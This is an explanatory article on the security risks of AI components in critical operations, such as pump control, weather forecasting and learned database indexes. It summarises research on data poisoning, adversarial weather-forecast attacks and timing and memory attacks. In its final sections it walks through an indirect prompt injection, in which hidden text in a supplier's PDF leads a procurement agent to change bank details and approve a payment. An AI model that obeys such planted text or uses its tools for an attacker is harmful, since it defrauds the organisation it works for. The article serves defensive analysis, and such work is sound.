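# Security risks of replacing conventional software and human decisions with AI in critical operations

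## What is being replaced, and how a threat model describes it

A critical operation is an activity whose failure can injure people, damage property or interrupt an essential service. Examples include supplying water and power, flying aircraft, treating patients and issuing storm warnings. People or conventional software made the decisions in these operations for most of their history. Conventional software follows explicit rules or tables that a person wrote. Operators are now handing some of these decisions to AI components. An AI component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from a trained model.

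Replacing a program or person with an AI model affects security because an attacker who wants to change a decision must target whatever produces it, and programs, models and people can be attacked in different ways. All three also make mistakes without an attacker. The useful comparison is therefore between the AI component and the specific program or person it replaces.

How far the change has gone is hard to measure, and neither of the two official statements cited here includes a count. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, states that AI systems that plan and act by themselves increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the US National Security Agency made a similar statement in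 October 2026 about operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment.

### One pump, three ways of deciding

A pump lifts water from a well into a town's storage tank, and something has to control when it stops. If it stops too late, the tank overflows. If it stops too early and stays off, the taps run dry. If it keeps running when the well is low, it draws in air, which may wreck it.

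The pump usually follows a written rule, stored in a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer wired to the sensors and the motor. The rule might stop the pump when the tank passes 4.5 metres or the well falls below 2 metres, and restart it when the tank drops to 3 metres and the well has recovered. Anyone who can read the program can work out what the pump will do at any pair of readings, and an engineer can test every branch. The rule fails when a threshold is wrong or a case was overlooked. For example, if the tank sensor sticks at 3.2 metres while the pump is running, the pump will always keep running until the tank overflows.

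A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect two years of records (tank level, well level, motor current, weather, hour of the day, and what happened next), and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit them. The model might stop the pump at 4.1 metres on a wet Sunday night and at 4.6 on a hot Monday morning, and save electricity by doing so. It might even expose the stuck sensor, because a level reading that stays flat while the motor runs doesn't match the records. But nobody wrote those stopping levels into the code, and reading it won't explain them. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2023) cites earlier work that describes this as a transfer of control from source code to data. No one has specified what the pump should do when it meets a combination of readings that never occurred in those two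 years.

The operator has a screen and a stop button. She can notice that the reading hasn't moved for an hour and phone the site. She may also know things no sensor measures, such as that the fire brigade is about to open the hydrants. But she gets tired, has eleven other screens to watch, and may decide differently from the colleague on the next shift.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) calls a system closed-loop when its output feeds back into its input, as the water level does here. In manual mode, humans control the system completely, and in open-loop mode it follows established settings, like a pump on a timer. Replacing the rule with a trained model leaves the loop closed. The model's decisions affect the readings it receives next, so a bad decision can lead the system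 into conditions that the training records cover poorly.

### What kind of model, and how much it may do

"AI" covers components that have little in common. A predictive model takes data and returns a number or a category, such as the probability that the tank will be full within forty minutes. A language model takes text and returns text. It could read the maintenance log and shift notes and draft a recommendation about the pump. Its makers usually build in some randomness, so it may give different answers to the same question, which would be unusual for a PLC.

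An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the common type as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow to pursue a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime. Some agents can create sub-agents for parts of the job. An agent told to keep the tank above 3 metres as cheaply as possible might check the weather forecast, lower the stop threshold and book a technician, though nobody listed those steps.

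The terms "AI" and "agent" are used loosely in this field. The main official text on the subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Its broad category of AI techniques includes ladder logic, the usual notation for rules in programmable logic controllers (PLCs), although the guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents. Vendors sometimes call a learned controller an "agent" even when it uses neither language nor tools. A system should be classified by whether a person wrote its behaviour or a training process produced it.

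How much the component may do is a separate matter from what kind of model it is:

- **It advises.** The model displays "stop the pump soon" and the operator decides.
- **It acts under approval.** The model prepares the stop command, and the command goes out only when the operator confirms it.
- **It acts alone.** The model's output goes to the motor.

CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations staff can put through their normal procedure for approving changes, from active systems, which directly influence control. It cautions that a problem with an active system can escalate before operators notice it. An attacker who corrupts a passive system achieves nothing unless the operator follows its bad advice, but if a corrupted system acts on its own, only the plant's other protections can stop it.

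Two recent deployments are at opposite ends of this range. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that its AI controllers now directly run acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. This process uses a chemical called amine to wash carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of raw gas. The controllers were trained in a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards actions that score well. After an evaluation, Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed in place, and extended their control in three phases. Yokogawa reports initial results of 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam use, around 5 per cent less power use and far less manual intervention.

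These early figures come from the vendor and cover only efficiency and stability. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Yokogawa's definition of such AI includes handling unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but the announcement has no measurements of that extent or of how the controllers respond to false readings.

In the weather case, AI gives guidance to human forecasters at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA launched a suite of operational AI forecasting models on 17 December 2025. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its traditional counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an emulator of NOAA's conventional Global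 Forecast System. The conventional system calculates the weather from physical equations, while the emulator has learned to produce similar forecasts without solving them. NOAA also runs a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based forecasts to represent uncertainty better, so the older method remains in use. A bad forecast can still do great harm if a warning depends on it, but a person decides whether to issue the warning.

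### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA uses it to place both established and potential uses of AI:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of the data that trains predictive models |
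| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control systems for one process | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, and "historians" that store past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
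| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data together |

For the pump, the tank sensor and motor are at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the operator's screen at level 2, the archive of readings at level 3 and the billing department at level 4. According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. In this arrangement, language models, which have the least predictable output, are furthest from the motors.

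That describes typical practice, but some products already depart from it. The Fadhili controllers run the process, which goes beyond the alerting that CISA gives as its level 2 example. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* quotes a product manager for GENESIS, a supervisory control package, who expects language models to run on site, inside the plant's own systems. So far his examples are limited to an assistant that draws symbols for operator screens and a prototype machine-learning fault detector.

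People who sell and secure such systems disagree about how much this changes. A manager at Rockwell Automation tells the magazine that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed", and a past president of the International Society of Automation sees little risk from embedded AI in a plant that follows the ISA/IEC 62443 standards. Those standards divide a plant into zones and permit only explicitly allowed traffic between them. The argument holds for a model that sends data out or receives commands from outside, but it is much weaker for one that gives a wrong output on ordinary sensor readings, because the zone allows that traffic.

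### Safety and security

Safety deals with harm caused by failures, while security deals with harm caused by an adversary. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. If the tank has a float switch near the brim that cuts power to the motor through its own wire, without involving the PLC, that switch is a functional safety measure. The traditional aims of security are confidentiality, integrity (nobody alters the data or the program improperly) and availability (the system works when someone needs it).

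Safety and security rarely overlap in an office, but they do in a plant because, according to Stouffer and colleagues, logic executing in operational technology (OT) directly affects the physical world. For example, a tank can overflow because a sensor is stuck or because an attacker has forged its reading.

The arithmetic behind the protection differs, though, between accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Suppose the tank sensor and the float switch each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of being faulty on a given night. If the faults are independent, both devices will be faulty on about one night in 16 million. Someone who wants an overflow will disable both on the same night, so the two probabilities can no longer be multiplied. A system can therefore pass a correct safety calculation that assumes independent faults and still have no protection against an intruder.

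The two aims can also conflict. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is good practice in the billing department, but on the pump console during an overflow, it could shut out the one person who can help. Stouffer and colleagues therefore rank integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality in OT, and treat safety as an overarching priority.

### A threat model for the pump

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can reach, what they want and what the defender trusts. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* more broadly, as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack side and the defence side. The software security foundation OWASP divides the work into similar parts: the entry points where an attacker could interact with the system, the assets an attacker would want, and the trust levels, which are the access rights given to outsiders. According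 to OWASP, most methods answer one or more of four questions about what system is being studied, how it could fail or be attacked, what to do about those dangers, and whether the work was thorough enough.

For the pump under its written rule, the model might look like this:

| Part | The pump under the written rule |
|---|---|
| Attackers | A disgruntled technician; a criminal after a ransom; a hostile government |
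| Entry points | The sensor and its cable; the PLC's programming port; the engineering workstation that loads new programs; the screen where operators set thresholds; the supplier's remote-access link; the office network, if it connects to any of these |
| Goals | Flood the site, cut off the town, burn out the motor, or hide any of these from the operator |
| Trusted parts | The reading matches the real level; the PLC holds the program the engineers loaded; staff with workstation accounts are honest; the float switch works |

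The general OT incidents that Stouffer and colleagues list apply easily to the pump. An intruder could raise the stop threshold from 4.5 metres to 6, send the operator's screen a constant reading of 3.2 metres so that she sees nothing wrong, or jam the float switch. One defence is the physical key on many PLCs, which Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving in the "Run" position except during programming.

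Attacks of this type are uncommon so far. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Dragos, another vendor, reports that several groups have moved from reconnaissance to mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so their reading of the trend deserves some caution, but intruders have tried to get from office systems into plant controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes intruders in the office systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey region of Mexico. They identified a gateway connected to the plant's control environment and tried to find a way through it, but failed. Dragos found no sign that they had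 compromised the operational systems.

The stolen configuration files point to a weakness of written rules. Anyone who copies the pump's program knows, to the centimetre, which false reading will keep the motor running. But the defender knows the program just as precisely, and can list in advance every effect a false reading could have.

The table does not list the archive of past readings as an entry point, and under the written rule it shouldn't. An attacker who rewrites last year's tank levels will corrupt some reports and perhaps a few bills, but the pump will still stop at 4.5 metres.

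## Attacks that become possible when a learned model replaces explicit rules

Once a trained model controls the pump, an intruder can attack it through the archive of past readings. Engineers retrain the model on last year's recorded tank levels, so an intruder who alters those records can change the level at which the pump stops next year without touching the PLC, the sensor or the motor.

According to *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), replacing explicit rules with a learned model changes the inside of a program in two ways that make new attacks possible.

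The trained model uses more readings than the written rule, as well as the archive, so an attacker has more data to alter. Someone who watches how the model behaves may also be able to work out what was in its data.

The other change is that worst-case guarantees are weaker. Designers of a conventional algorithm can often prove a limit that holds for every input, such as the maximum number of steps a search will take, whereas training usually improves average performance on typical data. Average performance is a reasonable guide to the risk of accidents, but an attacker will look for the worst input and use it repeatedly.

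Schuster and colleagues turn this into a three-step method for finding attacks:

1. Identify each learned part, the information flows it adds, and how its worst case compares with that of the conventional version.
2. Work out which known attacks on models these changes allow. An adversarial input, which someone has altered to produce a wrong output, needs a path from the attacker's input to that output, or a model that copes badly with odd inputs. Data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, needs some influence over that data. Leakage needs a path from the training data to something the attacker can observe.
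3. Work out who could carry out each attack on the whole system, and what they would gain.

For the pump, step 1 shows that there is a path from the archive to the motor, and no proof that the model will stop the pump in time for every combination of readings. Under step 2, forged readings and a poisoned archive are therefore both possible attacks. (With a language model, the altered input might be a sentence that the model follows as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.) Step 3 takes the rest of the plant into account. A poisoned model can't flood the site unless the float switch also fails, but only the operator protects the town from a model that has learned to leave the pump off, so training the model to do that is probably the more serious attack.

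Step 3 also rules out attacks that work just as well without machine learning. A user can overload any job scheduler by submitting enormous jobs, so Schuster and colleagues don't count that as a new risk. They surveyed nine classes of learned system and found that the risk rises most where users who don't trust each other share the learned part. They also point out that attackers have repeatedly exploited some much older components that adapt to past inputs, such as processor caches.

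### Three learned database components

Schuster and colleagues tested the method on database components, where the model affects how quickly an answer arrives but not the answer. Using a model this way is less drastic than having one run a pump, but it still matters to hospitals, utilities and public offices because their staff share large databases and have different access rights.

A query optimiser decides how a database carries out a request, for example which tables it reads first. Postgres's optimiser uses rules and estimates that engineers wrote. BAO, a learned optimiser that Microsoft uses in production, chooses between several configurations of the Postgres optimiser and retrains itself on recent queries. A query from the latest training batch therefore tends to run faster, which another user can detect by timing it.

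To measure the leak, the researchers took 167 complex queries and trained BAO repeatedly, with and without each query among its 100 training examples. The simulated attacker ran the query, inferred from the running time which configuration BAO had chosen, and guessed whether anyone had run the same query recently. A guess of "yes" was right more than 90 per cent of the time for 25 per cent of the queries, and a guess of "no" was equally reliable for 47 per cent. The attacker could make such confident guesses in only about one in four trials for "yes" and one in seven for "no". With BAO's learning switched off, the running times hardly differed. In a public office, an employee might use a leak like this to learn whether the auditors had run a particular fraud check.

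A database index locates records by their keys. The usual kind, a B-tree, stores keys in a branching structure that limits the number of steps for any data. A learned index such as ALEX predicts a record's position from its key with fitted straight lines, then corrects the prediction with a short search. ALEX leaves gaps for new keys and splits sections that become crowded. To save time, it never redistributes space it has already allocated. This rarely matters with ordinary data, but if new keys keep landing in the same narrow range, ALEX keeps doubling one of its internal tables while spare space elsewhere stays empty.

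The attacker in this experiment needed only the right to insert keys and a rough idea of their range. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, ALEX crashed within 14 seconds, after 14 million insertions, or only about 112 MB of data at eight bytes a key. A server with 512 GB lasted 12 to 15 minutes, whereas the same number of ordinary insertions never needed much more than 10 GB. A B-tree has no equivalent weakness because its limits hold for any order of insertion. But conventional software isn't always immune. Schuster and colleagues cite work from 2003 which found that many common data structures have resource-intensive edge cases that an attacker can trigger on purpose.

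The PGM index is a learned index with good worst-case limits on both time and memory, so an attacker can't crash it this way, but they could still learn something about other people's data by timing lookups of their own. The researchers loaded the index with two artificial data sets of the same size but different shape, added 100 keys that belonged to the attacker, and timed lookups of only those keys. At one setting, the lookups took an average of 330 nanoseconds with the first data set and 276 with the second, because the index needed three levels for the first and two for the second. A B-tree took 185 nanoseconds with both.

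The experiment distinguished between just two very different distributions and averaged over 50 runs. A gap of 54 nanoseconds would also be much harder to measure across a network than on the same machine. But a better worst-case guarantee wouldn't close the leak, because the leak comes from the index adapting to the data. Making every lookup take equally long would close it, but would sacrifice the speed that justified the learned index.

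### Why many small changes can add up

Models that combine many readings have another weakness, which a little algebra explains. Suppose a model computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

from n readings x, with a weight w for each reading and a constant b, and acts when the score crosses a threshold. An attacker can change each reading by at most e. The score moves furthest if every change has the same sign as its weight (up where the weight is positive, down where it is negative). Each reading then contributes e × |wᵢ|, and the total shift is e times the sum of all the |wᵢ|.

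With 1,000 readings, an average absolute weight |wᵢ| of 0.01 and a change of e = 0.1 in each reading, the model's score can shift by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. In a rule that compares a single reading with a threshold, the value being compared shifts by only 0.1. If the score and the single reading are each 0.5 short of their thresholds, the attacker can trip the model but not the rule.

Testing with random errors would make the model look about three times steadier than the rule, even though coordinated changes can move it ten times as far as the rule. If each reading is off by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the errors cancel out, and with equal weights the model typically shifts by 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

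The result also depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who controls one sensor can change the model's output by only 0.001 but the rule's by the full 0.1, so the model is far safer against that attacker. The model is more vulnerable than the rule to someone who gets into a channel that carries all the readings. A hand-written formula with the same 1,000 weights would be just as sensitive, but engineers seldom write such formulas, while learning algorithms routinely produce them.

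For small changes to its input, a neural network usually behaves much like a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the current input. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate these weights.

Real attackers may not bother with tiny, coordinated changes to a model's input. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues drew on a full-access examination of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They argue that most attackers can't make such changes and have no reason to keep their changes small. For instance, someone can fool a self-driving car by projecting a picture of a pedestrian onto the road. Many of the weaknesses the researchers found were in ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. They also found that attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, so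 it helps to block a source after several suspicious inputs.

This objection applies to the pump, where forging one tank reading is easier than slightly altering a thousand. It applies less to weather forecasting, because forecasts combine a huge number of measurements from many owners and automatic checks reject implausible values. An attacker therefore has a good reason to keep the changes small.

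### False storms from slightly altered observations

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere at every point on a global grid. Weather services produce this estimate by data assimilation, which combines new measurements with a short forecast from the previous estimate. About 90 per cent of the data comes from satellites run by several countries.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacks GenCast, a learned forecasting model from Google. GenCast uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to turn random noise into a forecast for 12 hours ahead, removing the noise in 40 steps. It then repeats the process from its own forecast to forecast further ahead.

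The attacker chooses a place, a time and a false outcome, such as high winds over London in two days, and calculates which small changes to the starting state would bring the forecast closer to that outcome. An exact calculation through all 40 steps would take too much computing, so Imgrund and colleagues approximate it with two steps and refine the changes over 50 rounds. They keep the changes to each variable within a fixed noise budget and make them average zero.

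Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack as altering less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, roughly what one satellite contributes. However, the attack's budget limits only the size of the changes, and any number of the more than 5 million grid values may change. The largest budget adds noise of 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the gap between the earlier short forecast and the final estimate. They justify this budget on the grounds that about 100 satellites contribute data, so an average one accounts for more than 1 per cent of the observation error.

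The tests covered 100 populated places on random dates in 2022. A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from that day's normal value by more than a 99th-percentile threshold.

| Forecast variable | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the full 0.25 per cent | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08 per cent | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07 per cent |
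| Temperature | About 0.08 per cent | 24.6 °C | 2.96 per cent |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05 per cent | 221 mm | 0.20 per cent |

The detection figures assume a defender who knows exactly how much natural noise to expect, which no weather service does. They are for attacks that add just enough noise to reach the extreme threshold. The same test caught two older attack methods, designed for image generators and robots, more than 95 per cent of the time in five of six cases.

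The attack could also hide real events. In a rerun of the forecast for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. In another rerun, it removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the coast, so that the storm plausibly appeared to weaken over the sea. A third attempt, on the European heat wave of 2006, lowered the forecast temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have noticed.

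In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) limit more tightly where the changes may occur. Their method, WAAPO, can restrict the changes to one variable or one region and keeps them smooth, so that no visible patch appears on the map. They used it on FourCastNet, another learned model, to try to make its 24-hour forecast resemble conditions five days ahead. Changing only the temperature near the ground shifted the temperature forecast substantially. When they confined the changes to South America, the forecast there changed but didn't match the intended temperatures, possibly because the model mixes information between regions.

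Arif and colleagues stress that their changes were smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. In the temperature attack, the total change was 0.57 times the size of the noise. But this compares totals across all 20 of the model's variables, and the attack altered only one. On average, each altered temperature changed about two and a half times as much as it would have under the random noise. The GenCast result is therefore better evidence that very small changes are enough.

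### What the attacker must control, and how physics-based models compare

Both attacks need a copy of the model, which is realistic at present because developers have published many of the leading weather models. An attacker without a copy would have to try different inputs and learn from the resulting forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trial inputs, a low number for such attacks, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

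Control over the measurements is the bigger obstacle. The experiments altered the finished grid, but a real attacker who had compromised a satellite could alter only what that satellite reports, before assimilation combines it with other data. The noise budget gives a plausible limit on the size of that influence, but it doesn't show that one satellite could produce the exact pattern of wind, temperature and humidity changes the attack requires. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect it to narrow as learned models begin to work directly from raw observations. The attacker would also have to keep altering the satellite's reports, since each new forecast starts from new data.

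An attacker who can change a model's input directly still can't always produce the output they want. *GraphCast* is a learned model whose forecasts can feed a separate program that tracks tropical cyclones. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) reports that the attack on this combination sometimes failed because the desired track was too far from the original. In other cases, there may have been no permissible change to the input that would make GraphCast produce the forecast needed for that track.

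Physics-based models are also sensitive to their starting state, because small differences grow in the atmosphere itself. Weather services routinely run these models many times from slightly different starting states and use the spread of the results to judge how certain a forecast is. Someone who could alter the starting state could therefore also influence a conventional forecast to some extent.

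Neither Imgrund's group nor Arif's ran their altered inputs through a physics-based model, so their results don't show how much of the weakness is specific to learned models. A learned model may respond to patterns with no physical meaning that physical equations might damp out. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) makes a related distinction between changes that reflect plausible variations in the atmosphere and adversarial changes that exploit quirks of a model. Plausible changes would presumably move a physics-based forecast as well.

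Imgrund and colleagues nevertheless recommend delaying large-scale use of learned weather models unless weather services can fully trust their data. That recommendation seems too strong without the missing comparison. Their point about cross-checking is more convincing. If a service consults a physics-based model only when the learned model predicts something extreme, it may catch a storm that an attacker has fabricated, but it will never check whether an attacker has hidden a real one. Running both models all the time, as NOAA does, would at least show when their forecasts differ. Forecasters would still have to decide which model was right, and the learned one sometimes predicts extreme events earlier.

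Engineers have proved limits on the outputs of neural networks much smaller than weather models, such as one for aircraft collision avoidance, but according to Imgrund and colleagues, no certifiably robust weather models exist yet.

### Poisoned records and retraining

An attacker can poison training data months before the model makes a decision, whereas an adversarial input has to be present at the time. For example, an intruder could edit the pump's archive so that on hot Monday mornings a level of 4.9 metres always looks harmless. After the next retraining, the model would run the pump for longer on those mornings and behave normally at other times, including during most tests.

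The equivalent attack on the written rule is to raise the stop threshold in the PLC, which an engineer can discover by comparing the program with the approved copy. This comparison can't reveal tampering in a retrained model, because retraining changes its parameters anyway. The archive also tends to be less protected than the controller, so an operator who trains a model on it should guard it as carefully as the control program.

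An attacker can sometimes poison a system without editing any records. Schuster and colleagues describe software that tunes a database to the machine it runs on. Another program could use up memory during tuning, and the database would end up with settings for a much smaller machine. Systems that keep learning from their own measured performance are harder to poison in one respect, because an outsider may influence the inputs but not the measurements. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the labels or scores directly, so less is known about the more realistic case in which the attacker can't.

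*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) measures how much poisoned data can enlarge the PGM index. This index represents the positions of its keys with straight line segments and starts a new segment whenever the error would become too large. False keys that disrupt the pattern of the data force it to use more segments, which makes it larger. In a small illustration, two false keys turn one segment into three. In the experiments, false keys amounting to 10 per cent of the data made the index up to 120 times larger. A conventional B+-tree grows in proportion to the number of keys, so the same insertions would enlarge it by roughly 10 per cent.

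The figure of 120 is the worst result, and it assumes an attacker who knows every legitimate key and can insert false ones before the database builds the index. Sato and colleagues also calculated that no other choice of keys could have produced more than 1.92 times as many segments in any of their tests. The index's worst-case guarantees still hold under attack, but it loses much of the advantage over a B+-tree that was the reason for installing it.

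ALEX behaved quite differently when Jue (2026) tested it in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*. Adding up to 20 per cent false keys before the index was built slowed lookups by at most 3 per cent, which was within measurement noise. Inserting keys into the running index slowed lookups by up to 2.8 times, and random insertions did about as much harm as ones that exploited knowledge of the index's internal structure. The effect was much weaker on the Facebook data set. Jue didn't run this second test on a B-tree, so the slowdown can't be compared with that of a conventional index. He also warns that naturally uneven data can look like an attack.

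How easily a learned component can be poisoned depends on its design, its data and whether the attacker acts before or after it goes into service, so an operator can't judge the risk just from knowing that the component is learned. These experiments measured size and speed. Neither study tested poisoning in a controller, where it would change the decisions.

### Models and libraries from outside suppliers

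Many operators start from a model that someone else trained, or build on a shared library. Chen and Babar warn that this makes it easier for attacks to spread from one system to another. They cite a study of Android apps built on Google's TensorFlow Lite library, in which more than 87 per cent of the apps were structurally similar. An adversarial attack succeeded on all ten apps that the researchers chose as representative. If fifty water utilities adapted their pump controllers from the same model, an attacker who learned to fool one might be able to fool many of the others.

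Attackers also tamper with conventional software before it reaches the customer, as Schuster and colleagues note. Tampering is harder to find in a model. An expert can, in principle, find the harmful lines in a suspicious program, but can't tell from a model's parameters that it misbehaves on hot Monday mornings. The difference may be smaller in practice, since few water utilities examine the code inside the controllers they buy.

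Many security experts favour publishing a system's design so that outsiders can find its flaws. Evtimov and colleagues point out that publishing a learned model's parameters also lets an attacker calculate the most effective changes to its inputs, as Imgrund's group did with GenCast. Evtimov's group found that designers of machine-learning systems prefer to keep the details secret, which gives some protection until the details get out.

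Repairs can also be slow, because other programs often expect a model's outputs to follow a particular pattern that retraining may break. Evtimov and colleagues saw organisations keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data, which left known weaknesses open for long periods. They recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly.

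## Language models that read untrusted text and act on it

If a language model reads the maintenance log for the town's pump and can book repairs or change settings, the wording of a contractor's note in that log can affect what it does. An attacker who can write somewhere the model will read may not need to tamper with the archive, the sensors or the model itself.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model reads, aiming to make the model follow them. A user can attempt this directly by typing to the model. In an indirect attack, an outsider puts the instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. Indirect attacks are the bigger concern for hospitals, utilities and public offices because these organizations receive material from strangers all day.

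Prompt injections can come from companies as well as criminals. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the Chinese cloud provider had been sending visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and has promised to stop sending them.

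### Why a database can separate commands from data

Conventional software has a similar weakness. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can type a name, punctuation that ends the name, and then a command of their own, which the database will run. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most such databases use. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data to it in the 2010s.

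The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines which table to search and which column to compare. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and that text can only fill the slot. If the text contains a command, the database searches for it as a customer's name instead of running it.

A language model has no such slot. The software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document into a single text, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. Developers can put markers around the document and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model likely, not certain, to ignore those instructions.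 The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure to separate instructions from content first among six basic weaknesses of agents and calls it "instruction boundary collapse".

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that security staff who treat the two attacks as alike will look for a complete fix that probably doesn't exist. He suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its own.

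Ordinary programs can be confused deputies too. Suppose a printing service has permission to write to every folder on a server, and an employee who can't open the payroll folder asks it to save a print job over the payroll file. The programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's rights before saving. This works because each request includes the name of the person who made it.

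A language model's command doesn't identify who requested it. Any part of the model's input may have contributed, so the software that receives "raise the stop threshold" has no way to distinguish a command produced by the operator's request from one produced by the contractor's note. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with conventional software. Blocking suspicious phrases does little, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely. If the remaining risk is too great for a system's security, he concludes, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

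He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the contractor's note, the model could then do only what the contractor may do, such as add another note. The rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions, which reduces usefulness less.

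As David C argues, nothing guarantees the separation between instructions and data in a language model. How often that separation fails in practice has to be measured, and he doesn't rule out a proper fix, writing only that there is "a good chance" one will never appear. SQL injection was fixable, but it still peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with it, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer habits. Using parameterised queries correctly does prevent SQL injection, whereas training a model well only makes an attack less likely to work.

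### From a supplier's document to a payment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the confused deputy with a purchasing department. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments. An ordinary user could not do either, but the agent does both without setting off an alert.

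This scenario begins with a compromised tool, but the same guidance warns about malicious prompts in emails, and a document could start the same chain:

1. A supplier emails a quotation as a PDF. It contains a sentence in white letters on a white background, addressed to any AI system that processes it. The supplier has no access to the organisation's systems and needs none.
2. The agent's software extracts the text, including the invisible sentence, and adds it to the sequence that already holds the department's instructions.
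3. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured command to another program. This one changes the supplier's bank account and approves an advance payment.
4. The payment system checks who is asking. The request carries the agent's own valid credentials, and the agent may approve payments, so the system pays.
5. The audit log records that the procurement agent approved a payment to a known supplier at 10.42. Every word of the entry is accurate.

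The log entry would satisfy most auditors, but an ordinary payment log doesn't record what the model read just before it acted, which an investigator needs to know to find the cause. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

Suppose the department still uses a fixed approval workflow. A program copies the supplier's number, the amount and the bank account from the quotation into fields. It checks the amount against the order and the account against the one on file, and sends anything above a set limit to a manager. The program either discards the white sentence or puts it in a "remarks" field, whose wording doesn't affect what the workflow does next.

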